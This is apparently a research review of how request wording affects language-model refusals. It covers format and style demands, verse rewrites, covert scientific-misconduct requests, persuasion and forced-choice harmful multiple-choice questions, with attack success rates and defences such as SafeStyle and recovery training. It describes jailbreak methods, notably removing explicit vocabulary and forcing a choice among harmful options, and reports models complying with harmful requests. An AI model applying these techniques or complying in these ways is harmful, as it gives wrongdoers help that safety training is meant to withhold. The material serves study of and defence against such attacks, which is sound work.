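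A format demand can therefore keep a model from opening with a refusal, at least in the two 8-billion-parameter models tested. But each answer in the experiment was a single letter, so any claim about how a model continues after a list number or a heading is still an inference.

A format demand may affect refusal in ways other than by changing the answer's opening words. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, studied small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. Some changes, which they call refusal-escape directions, move the model from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a trade-off between removing every such direction and preserving useful answers to harmless requests. Adding a format demand might move a prompt in one of these directions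 before the model writes a word. However, the theory concerns continuous changes, and a real prompt can change only by whole tokens, so the theory shows that format demands could work this way without establishing that they do.

### Training models to recover midway through an answer

To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there, even in the middle of a sentence. They also mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness.

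The training raised the KL divergence on later tokens, as intended. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the rate at which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty harmful tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against attacks it hadn't covered. On AdvBench, the success rate of automatically found strings fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

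To test whether any extra safety training could explain some of this gain, Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary refusal examples instead. After 25 harmful tokens, it still gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for recovery training, so the gain came from the mid-answer examples. But recovery training worked less well when the harmful text came after the answer had begun as a refusal. The model then gave harmful answers 18% to 34% of the time, depending on the length of that text, and the rate fell below 6% only when training included such cases.

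The effect also weakens as the number of harmful tokens already in the answer grows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, while the original model almost never refused. They searched only the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, so they would have missed later refusals. Qi and colleagues warned that new attacks might bypass their fix, and retraining on harmful data sometimes undid it.

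Young's theory helps to explain why recovery training works at all. It adds a penalty for failing to turn back, which gives later positions a training signal of their own. Past the point where harm is settled, the ideal result is to add a fixed amount $\beta$ to the log-odds of a token that starts a recovery:

$$P_{\text{new}}=\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(P_{\text{base}})+\beta\big)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. With $\beta=5$, a 1% chance of recovering at a given token becomes about 60%. If the penalty shrinks with depth, so does $\beta$.

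More recent defences train on more varied openings or have the model assess the request before it replies. *INSEP* (2026) trains refusal after 86 different openings, including numbered steps, headings and the start of a code block, which are closer to the openings that a format demand produces. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before committing to a reply, and finds that the changes from training are concentrated around that decision instead of the first words. A format demand might then have less effect, but only if it still allows the assessment. Recovery training has a similar limitation, because a sudden refusal in prose breaks the format of a list or a JSON record, and software that enforces the format can prevent the refusal.

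## Requests for lists and other styles across 36 models

If the opening words of an answer matter as much as Qi and colleagues found, a harmful request should succeed more often when it asks for a list. In June 2025, Xiao and colleagues looked for this effect in existing safety-benchmark requests, many of which ask for a list, an article or a script. Earlier jailbreak research had mostly added text to such requests to make them succeed. Xiao and colleagues examined whether ordinary phrases already in the requests were raising the measured ASR.

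They call the increase *ASR inflation*:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\text{ASR}(\text{style phrase}+\text{core})-\text{ASR}(\text{core})$$

### Splitting the requests

OpenAI's GPT-4o split the requests, guided by five worked examples. After checking, 2,134 remained. AdvBench supplied 514 of these, so its near-duplicates have some influence on the pooled results. MedSafetyBench, a collection of unethical medical requests, supplied 446, and SORRY-Bench supplied 417. The other four collections supplied 99 to 260 each.

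All 36 models were open and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models of 2025 or late 2026.

### More compliance in 32 of 36 models

The ASR was higher with the style phrase in 32 of the 36 models (p = 0.0002). The test assumes the models are independent, but models from one family share training data and methods, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

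Inflation did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date. Across requests, it correlated only weakly with the style phrase's length (0.129, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation) and complexity (0.078).

GPT-4o was also the judge, so style may have affected the judge as well as the models. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed sentences around answers without changing the answers. One of these sentences led GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When the grading prompt told the model to ignore tone and framing, this fell to 1.7%.

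This kind of error probably didn't create the inflation. The large errors that Zhou and colleagues found made harmful answers look safe, which would hide compliance. Adding sentences to refusals changed at most 2.3% of verdicts for any language-model judge. Xiao and colleagues also repeated their evaluation with two models built for safety judging, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and found similar trends. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.767 and 0.858, respectively.

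Inflation may also make a model look less safe on one benchmark than on another that covers the same harms, if the first has more requests for articles or scripts. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting results for the core intents alone and for the same intents combined with different styles.

A later study supports this advice. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reworded harmful requests without changing their intent and gave them to five models. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the standard wording got an unsafe one in at least one other wording. Repeating the standard wording five times, with the software always picking the most probable token, exposed no new failures among 370 requests. Rewording harmless requests led to a comparable number of new refusals.

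### Does removing the style phrase also remove the request?

A stripped prompt such as "healthy snacks" only names a topic. A model might describe the topic in general terms or ask what the user wants, and neither answer would count as compliance. The stripped prompts could therefore have a lower ASR even if asking for a list does not itself make models more likely to comply.

The examples that Xiao and colleagues published suggest another problem, which is that splitting a request can change its meaning. They show one split request from each of the seven collections, and in six of them the core begins with a verb. A harmless equivalent would be "How can I fold a fitted sheet?" becoming "Fold a fitted sheet", which turns a request for instructions into a command for the model to do the folding. Some splits also dropped part of the harmful content. One request lost a condition about equipment,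 and one of the worked examples given to GPT-4o turned a request to list things that people can obtain into an instruction to obtain them.

Changing only the grammar of a harmful request can make models much more likely to comply. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, took 100 harmful requests written as commands and had a model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. They gave all eight versions to 16 open models, with ten attempts per request. Every model complied more often with some other form than with the commands. The largest increase for each model ranged from 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 points (Apertus 8B). In a closer study with one attempt per request, Gemma-2-2B complied with none of the commands but with 21 of the 100 versions that expressed the action as a noun.

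If the same holds for the benchmark requests, the two kinds of split bias the comparison in opposite directions. Cutting a request down to a noun phrase would make models more likely to comply with the stripped version, which would hide part of the style effect. Turning a question into a command would make them less likely to comply, which would exaggerate it. This is only a rough guide, because the noun versions in *Mood Matters* are not quite the same as bare topics. But the missing requests don't necessarily count against the finding, and the change from questions to commands may be the more serious flaw.

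In a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of style, Xiao and colleagues randomly selected 50 harmful intents from the seven collections, prepared them by hand and added the same six style phrases to each. On average across the 36 models, asking for Shakespearean English raised the ASR by 28.7 percentage points, a news story by 13.4, a poem by 10.2, a legal document by 5.1, code by 3.5 and a list by 1.5. The ASR rose in 31 models with Shakespearean English and in only 16 with a legal document.

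This only partly answers the objection, because each styled request was still compared with a bare core. However, "Create a list to" turns a core into a request just as well as "Write a news story to" does. If the presence of a request were the main cause, the two phrases should have had similar effects, but the effect of the news story was about nine times larger. The lack of a request in the baseline therefore probably explains little of the larger increases, unless asking for a list also makes models more cautious for some other reason.

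The experiment is much less convincing for lists. An increase of 1.5 points on 50 requests is less than one extra harmful answer per model, which is weak evidence that asking for a list makes a typical model comply. It also gives little support to the idea that a list demand works by displacing the usual opening of a refusal. The larger effects of other styles are hard to interpret too, because a poem or an archaic register may also disguise what the user wants. A better baseline for all six styles would be a plain request with no particular style, such as "Tell me about healthy snacks".

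### Attention and training data

Some models may be affected more than others because of differences in attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Xiao and colleagues found that models that gave more attention to the style phrase relative to the core tended to have more inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical).

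The correlation is best treated as suggestive, since it did not hold on two of the seven collections. The requests in XSTest are so blunt that models complied with only 3% of them on average, which left little inflation to explain. On MedSafetyBench, whose requests are more ambiguous, the models barely differed in their relative attention. The paper also acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all.

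The training data offers a more concrete explanation. OLMo's developers publish the examples they use to teach it to follow instructions, so the researchers could compare those examples with the benchmark requests. The style phrases that raised the ASR overlapped more with this data than the others did. A model that has seen thousands of harmless requests for articles, each followed by an article, may learn to respond to such requests by writing one.

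Other evidence also points to training data. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data of three open model families and found that between 59% and 87% of the prompts ended in a command, depending on the family and stage. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that some sentence patterns common in the harmless part of OLMo-2-7B's training data made the model refuse harmful requests less often, although others made it refuse more. (The paper shares two authors with *When Style Breaks Safety*, so it is not fully independent support.)

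### Training a model on lists and poems

An overlap with training data doesn't show that the data caused the effect, so Xiao and colleagues tested for causation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions. They trained some versions only on requests for lists, some only on requests for poems, and one on the original mix of styles. The style phrase came at either the start or the end of the instruction. They then tested every version on harmful requests in each style and repeated the whole experiment three times.

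All the fine-tuning raised the ASR, as in earlier work on harmless fine-tuning. Training on lists raised it most overall, including on requests in other styles, and the original mix raised it least. But the largest increases came when the harmful request had the same style as the training data. A model trained on poems, for example, became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for poems. The increase was smaller when the training data also contained instructions without a style phrase. The position of the phrase hardly mattered.

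A larger experiment fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style, then tested them on harmful requests in the same style. The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 28.0 percentage points after training on lists and 39.4 after training on poems. The effect varied widely between models. Training on lists added 26.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B but only 7.5 for Gemma-3-12B. Training on legal documents caused the largest increase in all three models, from 43.7 points for Gemma to 70.5 for Qwen.

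The training experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison of 36 models. The harmful requests were the same before and after training, so a missing request or a change of grammar cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that training on a style can weaken refusals in that style. It is less certain that this also happened when companies first trained the 36 models, because most of those companies don't publish their data.

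To check whether the model had only learned to react to particular words, the researchers also varied whether the training and test prompts shared a phrase and whether both asked for the same kind of answer. After training on "Create a list to", the ASR still rose clearly on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Training on instructions that merely began with "Create" had a much weaker effect. The model seems to have learned to comply with requests for lists in general, so filtering out a few stock phrases would not solve the problem.

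### Adding refusals in the same style

Xiao and colleagues propose a fix called SafeStyle, which adds a few harmful requests to the fine-tuning data, written in the same style as the harmless ones and answered with refusals. For example, a company training a model to write news stories would include a few harmful requests for news stories, each with a refusal. The main experiments used 50 such examples alongside 10,000 harmless instructions. Adding more lowered the ASR further but reduced the quality of answers to harmless requests.

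The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences:

- adding the same kind of safety examples in their original, mixed styles
- adding a safety instruction to the prompt when people use the model, but not during training
- freezing the layers of the model that seem to matter most for safety
- keeping the first few tokens of each answer close to the original model's, which is the penalty that Qi and colleagues had tested
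- paraphrasing the safety examples to resemble the fine-tuning data

The table gives Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each number is the change in ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests written in the style used for training.

| Defence | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
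| Mixed-style safety examples | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Safety instruction in use | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | −26.8 | −4.0 |
| Frozen layers | +15.5 | +25.3 | +26.2 | +31.8 | −13.6 | +24.9 |
| Penalty on first tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Paraphrased safety examples | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −4.9 | −2.4 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 |

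Matching the style mattered most for poems, where mixed-style safety examples still left the ASR 16.6 points higher than before training. For lists, mixed-style examples did almost as well as SafeStyle. The ASR dropped sharply for Shakespearean English partly because it started high. SafeStyle cut it by 50.5 points on Qwen2.5-3B, so the original model must have complied with at least half of the harmful requests in that style.

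Across three models and eight training sets, SafeStyle had the lowest ASR in 23 of 24 comparisons, though sometimes by only a tenth of a percentage point. It ranked near the middle for the quality of harmless answers. The penalty on first tokens also prevented most of the damage to Llama, but it ranked last for quality. This penalty limits how much the opening of an answer can change, which may make it harder to teach a new style.

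Two of the eight training sets were ordinary collections of instructions in many styles, and SafeStyle's advantage was smaller on these. On one, Dolly-15K, fine-tuning without a defence raised Llama's ASR by 41.6 points. Fine-tuning with SafeStyle lowered it by 4.5 points, and fine-tuning with mixed-style safety examples lowered it by 3.7. Matching styles seems worthwhile mainly when one style dominates the training data.

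SafeStyle is meant for people who adapt an existing model, and the experiments don't show whether it would remove the inflation in models as companies release them. Klerings and colleagues tested a similar idea at an earlier stage, while training the Llama-3.1-8B base model to follow instructions. When all the safety examples were commands, the model complied with 85% of harmful requests in the worst grammatical form, given ten attempts at each. Varying the form of the safety examples cut this to 8%, with little change on general ability tests. Recovery training, which teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, only narrowed the gap between commands and the worst form from 25 to 19 points on Gemma-2-9B.

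However, the varied examples raised compliance with plain commands from 0% to 23%, probably because fewer of the safety examples were now commands, while most of the harmless training data still consisted of commands. A company that adds safety examples in new styles may therefore need to keep the old ones too.

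## Tone, verse and indirect wording

Xiao and colleagues found that asking for the answer as a poem raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points. The request itself can also be a poem, or plain prose that never mentions the harmful part. Researchers try to change a request's wording without changing what it asks for. They don't always succeed, so the interpretation of their results depends largely on what else changed.

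### Harmful requests rewritten as verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiment of this kind in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful prompts in verse. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons, and covered 12 kinds of harm in equal numbers. The researchers sent the original and verse versions of each prompt once to each of 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected about 60,000 answers. Three open models judged every answer by majority vote. Five people labelled a sample of 600 answers, and their labels agreed strongly with the models' verdicts.

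The average ASR was 8.1% for the prose prompts and 43.1% for the verse. The increase varied widely between companies. The ASR rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. It rose in 24 of the 25 models, though by less than nine points in six of those, and fell from 2.3% to 0.6% in Claude Haiku 4.5. "Universal" is therefore too strong a word for the effect, at least if it means that verse works well on every model.

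The paper suggests that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they cannot work out what a metaphor refers to. In the GPT-5 family, the attack success rate (ASR) on the verse prompts rises with model size, from 1.5% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the middle one and 6.1% for the largest. But other families in the same results show the reverse. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b complied with 23.3% of the verse prompts and the larger gpt-oss-120b with 8.9%, and Qwen3-32B complied more often than the larger Qwen3-Max.

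The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, which had an average ASR of 62%. They reported no ASR for prose versions of these 20 requests, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

### How much of the effect comes from the verse

An increase of 35 points is too large to be noise, but the judging may have inflated it. The judges counted an answer as unsafe if it gave instructions or useful detail, or merely engaged with a harmful request in a compliant way. Unlike StrongREJECT, the scoring did not measure how useful an answer was. If a model replied to a metaphorical poem with equally vague advice, the attack could count as a success. Bisconti and colleagues describe their figures as a probable lower bound, but they also note that language-model judges tend to overstate how many answers are unsafe. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1,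 had written the poems.

A bigger problem is that the rewriting changed more than the style. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same lab, used the same benchmark and the same model to write the verse. Its published instructions told the model to disguise the request and make it ask for practical guidance. A prompt that didn't originally ask for practical guidance may therefore have asked for it in verse. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average.

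The follow-up tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, and again found a large gap on the main set, with an ASR of 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse. It also included 20 poems, each paired with a prose version, in the same four risk areas as the earlier hand-written poems. People labelled these answers and judged them unsafe for 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs on one model can't rule out an effect of verse, but the similar results show why the missing prose figure for the earlier hand-written poems matters.

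Sorokoletova and colleagues then tried to find out which part of a poem was responsible. Using 30 pairs for each test, they removed one device at a time from poems that had worked, and added it to prose that the model had refused. No single device accounted for the effect. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of 30 poems, and adding rhyme to prose led to unsafe answers for 7 of 30 requests. In those seven cases, however, adding rhyme had also replaced openly harmful words with synonyms. So they put the harmful words from the prose into the poems and took them out of the prose. This reliably changed whether the model refused, while substituting fairly neutral words did not. The researchers conclude that the attack needs both an irregular style and a lack of explicit vocabulary.

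The same lab ran all of these replications. Its largest later test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), covered 31 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rewriting AILuminate prompts in five literary and scholarly styles raised the ASR from 3.8% to about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, at 9.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 81.0%. None of the five styles was verse, so the weakness isn't specific to poetry. But each style also gave the model a text-analysis task, which might lower refusal by itself, and the judges were told to label doubtful answers unsafe. The result is stronger evidence that elaborate rewriting still works on 2026 models than evidence that changing the tone alone works.

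### Misconduct requests that leave out the key fact

Ordinary wording can also be indirect. Someone could ask for a flattering description of a flat, or for one that doesn't mention the damp. Both requests could produce the same text, but only the second makes the omission explicit.

*SciIntBench* (2026) compares overt and covert requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as fabrication, plagiarism and breaches of data privacy. Each of its 270 research scenarios has one legitimate version and four that would break the rules of research, ranging from most overt to most covert. Models complied more often with the covert versions than the overt ones. Newer models did better overall, but this gap remained.

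Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, used the benchmark to test whether models comply because they don't recognize the misconduct. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-4o. They asked each model whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, then sent it the request itself in a separate conversation.

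The models recognized 98% of the most overt requests as misconduct and refused 85%. They recognized 91% of the most covert requests but refused only 33%. Recognition fell by 7 points and refusal by 52, so failure to recognize misconduct can explain only a small part of the drop in refusals. The gap between recognition and refusal varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of all the misconduct requests it recognized, and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

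The recognition figures probably overstate somewhat how well the models recognize misconduct, because the models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct. Since the question and the request came in separate conversations, the results show that a model can identify the problem when asked, but not that it does so while answering.

To find out which features of a request affect refusal, the researchers chose 50 prompts for each of four features and had Claude Fable 5.1 change only that feature. It refused to rewrite 40 of the 200. GPT-5.5 checked the rest, and 116 passed. All eight models then received both the original and the rewritten version of each prompt. The table shows the refusal rates that Meguimtsop and Acuna report.

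| Change to the request | Prompts | Refusal before | Refusal after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 52% | 88% | +36 (29.7 to 42.2) |
| States the facts that the text would conceal | 32 | 49% | 65% | +16 (10.6 to 21.9) |
| States the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% | +8 (3.5 to 12.2) |
| Gives the goal as a better document, not misleading readers | 13 | 44% | 41% | −3 (−9.6 to 5.8) |

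The largest change, 36 points, is the hardest to interpret because it comes largely from a change in what the user asked for. A person who asks whether an act is acceptable wants a judgement, not help carrying it out. A model that replies "no, that would mislead your readers" has fully answered the question, but the judge was looking for help with misconduct and presumably counted the reply as a refusal. Phrasing a request as a question does not make refusal more likely in general. When Klerings and colleagues turned harmful commands into questions that still sought the same help, Gemma-2-2B complied with 10 to 17 out of 100, depending on the form of the question, and with none of the original commands.

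The second row is a fairer test of wording because the user wants the same text in both versions of the request. Naming the concealed facts raised the refusal rate by 16 points, even though the models could usually recognize the misconduct without them. An analysis of the whole benchmark compared requests with the same framing, type of misconduct and level of intent. Requests that stated the concealed facts had a refusal rate 9 points higher than those that did not. Requests for text that could be accurate but misleading by omission had a rate 7 points lower than requests for text that was itself false or improper.

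These estimates are less precise than the intervals suggest, because the 256 pairs of answers in the second row come from only 32 prompts. The sample also includes only prompts that Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to rewrite, which may have excluded the most blatant ones.

Two simple fixes worked fairly well. A standing instruction to state, before responding, whether the request would facilitate misconduct raised refusal of the most covert requests from 33% to 76%. Reminding the model of ten principles of responsible research and telling it not to help break them raised refusal to 71%. Refusal of legitimate requests rose much less, from 2% to 6% with the first fix and 4% with the second. The gains varied by model. With the first fix, refusal of the most covert requests rose from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

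### Persuasion with the tone held constant

The main experiment on flattery and appeals to authority was designed to control for tone. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. They matched each prompt that used one of seven principles of persuasion with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that used none. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Praise, the principle closest to tone, raised it from 19% to 26%.

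Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on which persuasion principle they were written to match, although the models and the drugs were the same throughout. The supposedly neutral setting of a request affected compliance more than persuasion did on average.

### Unfamiliar style, missing cues or a different reading of intent

Bisconti and colleagues attribute their results to the unfamiliar style of verse, since safety training covered mostly prose. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a commentary on the study, connects this explanation to the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

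The best evidence that form matters by itself comes from research on grammar rather than poetry. Klerings and colleagues built a simple classifier, trained only on commands, to detect harmful requests from a model's internal state. It was right about 70% of the time on new commands, and about as often on the same requests in seven other grammatical forms. The internal signal of harm was therefore similar across forms, but compliance varied widely. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature of Gemma-2-2B that responds to commands, the model refused all 97 of the harmful requests in other forms that it had previously answered. When they strengthened random features instead, it refused only 18% of them. Refusal in this model seems to depend on the combination of harmful content and a familiar form.

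Putting explicit words back into the poems brought refusals back while the text was still verse, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the effect of verse. Exposure to a style is also not enough to protect a model, since training on harmless poems increased vulnerability in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

The second explanation is that the rewritten requests lack the cues that usually trigger a refusal. This fits the word swaps in the poems and the effect of stating concealed facts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) adds evidence that a single word can make small open models refuse a harmless request. Replacing the word most likely to trigger refusal also made these models refuse harmful prompts less often, though their answers became only slightly more harmful. Fewer refusals don't always mean much more usable help, which is another reason to be cautious about the 43% in the verse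 study.

Models might also read a different intent into the request, taking a poem for a literary exercise or an omission for ordinary editing. The 8-point effect of stating a motive gives this some support. Changing the stated goal should be a more direct test, but that rewrite was tried on only 13 prompts and its interval includes zero. Other evidence counts against a simple version of the idea. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found that an open model refused harmful statements less often when the wording withheld the speaker's endorsement, and that restoring the endorsement only partly restored refusal.

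Of the three explanations, missing cues have the most direct support, because refusals returned when researchers put the cues back. But the existing experiments make the explanations hard to separate. Stating a concealed fact supplies a cue and also makes the user's intent plainer, and rewriting a request as verse can change its style, vocabulary and apparent purpose at once. A better test would write each request in both verse and prose, each with explicit and with vague wording, and keep the length and task the same. The word swaps tested on Qwen3-14B come close to this design, but they cover only 30 pairs on one model, and the models that resisted verse best may behave differently.

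## Harmful multiple-choice questions with no option to refuse

A multiple-choice question offers a model only a few answers, and a refusal may not be one of them, whereas a demand for a list or a poem leaves it free to write almost anything. For example, the question "How can I get out of doing the washing-up?" might be followed by four excuses. None of them fits the view that the person should just do the washing-up, but someone who thinks so can still say it. A model can also reply with something other than the listed options, because they are only text in the prompt and no software enforces them.

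In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmful multiple-choice questions with no option to refuse. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese, each asking how to do something harmful and offering four harmful ways to do it, then translated them into English. The questions are split equally among five categories: public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, property crime and invasion of privacy. They vary in severity, and the redacted examples in the paper include avoiding a promised payment and damaging a competitor's reputation.

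The 14 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. All date from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3-8B was tested with and without reasoning, which makes 15 settings.

### Seven formats

Each question appeared in seven formats, which added demands step by step. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied, averaged across the 15 settings and calculated from the counts Chen and colleagues publish. The strict measure is meant to count only answers with usable detail.

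| Format | Chinese | English | Chinese, strict | English, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Four options added, no instruction | 9.2 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 23.8 | 31.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| Asks for a choice | 39.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| Asks for a choice and reasons | 56.3 | 55.9 | 53.4 | 51.7 |
| Also asks for a concrete procedure | 35.0 | 50.8 | 33.4 | 47.6 |
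| Also invites a better method | 32.6 | 46.8 | 31.6 | 44.1 |

When the Chinese items changed from open questions to forced choices with reasons, compliance rose from 1.0% to 31.0% for GPT-4o, from 0.0% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.0% to 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 went from 0.3% to 1.7%, but a difference of only four questions is weak evidence of any change. Reasoning before answering lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance on the Chinese forced choices only slightly, from 96.0% to 86.7%.

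### What the judges counted

GPT-4o judged the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 96% of a sample of 300. But the main measure sets a low bar, because it counts any answer that prefers or justifies a harmful option, even though the user supplied that option. Choosing one of four listed ideas may help a wrongdoer much less than answering the open question would.

The paper's strict measure is supposed to fix this by counting only answers that contain steps, concrete procedures or information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. On the Chinese items, the average by this measure rose from 4.7% for the open question to 53.4% for the forced choice with reasons.

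However, the strict judge's instructions were looser than the definition. They also counted answers that supported the harmful option with a logical reason or a mechanism, as the fifth format asks. In English, 78% of the compliant answers passed the strict test when the prompt asked only for a choice, and 93% passed when it also asked for reasons. The 53.4% therefore better measures how many answers argued for a harmful option than how many gave usable instructions. It is still a large failure to refuse, since the same models rarely complied with the open questions.

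### Refusals returned when the prompt asked for a procedure

Asking for a concrete procedure lowered average compliance on the Chinese items by 21 points, with drops in 14 of the 15 settings. Compliance should have risen again if each new demand simply added pressure to comply. Qwen3-Max's compliance fell from 65.7% to 20.3%, and then to 12.7% when the prompt also invited a better method. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance fell from 78.0% to 6.0%, slightly below its rate on the open questions.

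The effect varied by model and language. Qwen3-4B's compliance rate barely changed, from 92.3% to 90.0%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 6.3% to 19.0%. In English, the average compliance rate fell by only 5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost stopped complying in Chinese, still complied with 49.7% of the English items. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the languages.

The reversal most likely occurs because asking for a procedure changes what the user wants as well as the form of the answer. Choosing an option and defending it can be a kind of commentary, but a person could follow a procedure. Asking for one may also make the harm more obvious, as stating the concealed facts did in the misconduct requests.

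*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) supports this from the other direction. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests that the model being tested sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 265 cases, the original request was for something usable, such as instructions or code, and a rewritten version asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered the rewritten version on all four attempts in 263 of these cases, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference.

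Jordan left clearly harmful requests out of this test and included no control condition in which the wording changed but the user still wanted instructions. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that newer models are sensitive to whether an answer would be usable.

Demands for steps and detail may therefore make the usual refusal opening less likely while also making the request look more dangerous. These opposing effects could be one reason why asking for a list had so little effect on average in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, though nobody has tested that. The reversal was incomplete. With a procedure demanded, average compliance on the Chinese items was still seven times as high as on the open questions.

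### Questions written by other models

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 Chinese questions each. Models complied much more often with these questions. The table gives the compliance rates for two of the most resistant models when the prompt asked for a choice and reasons.

| Who wrote the questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 1.7% |
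| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 82.7% |

The reversal also mostly disappeared. On the questions written by GPT-5, Qwen3-Max complied every time, whether or not the prompt asked for a procedure.

The researchers suggest that stronger models write harder questions that lie closer to the boundary of what a model should refuse. They say wording and directness may also contribute. A less worrying possibility is that some of the questions are milder, because GPT-5 has had extensive safety training and may have written options that are only slightly objectionable. The paper reports no strict measure for these questions, so its results can't rule this out.

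The other formats show that forcing a choice was often unnecessary to get models to comply. On the questions written by GPT-5, listing the options without an instruction to choose raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 5.3% to 91.3%. The options themselves were largely what made these questions effective. The results are a good reason not to rely on one set of human-written questions, but they are poor evidence about how much harm a forced choice can cause.

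### From "should I answer?" to "which option fits?"

Chen and colleagues argue that a forced choice directs the model to compare the options, whereas an open question leaves it to decide whether to respond at all. This is a version of competing objectives, in which the instruction to choose conflicts with the training to refuse.

Their results for GPT-4o on the Chinese items fit this account quite well. GPT-4o complied with 1.0% of the open questions and 1.3% when the prompt only listed the options. When the prompt had no options but asked for an answer with detailed reasons, it complied with 8.7%. With both the options and the instruction to choose and explain, it complied with 31.0%, far more than the sum of the separate effects.

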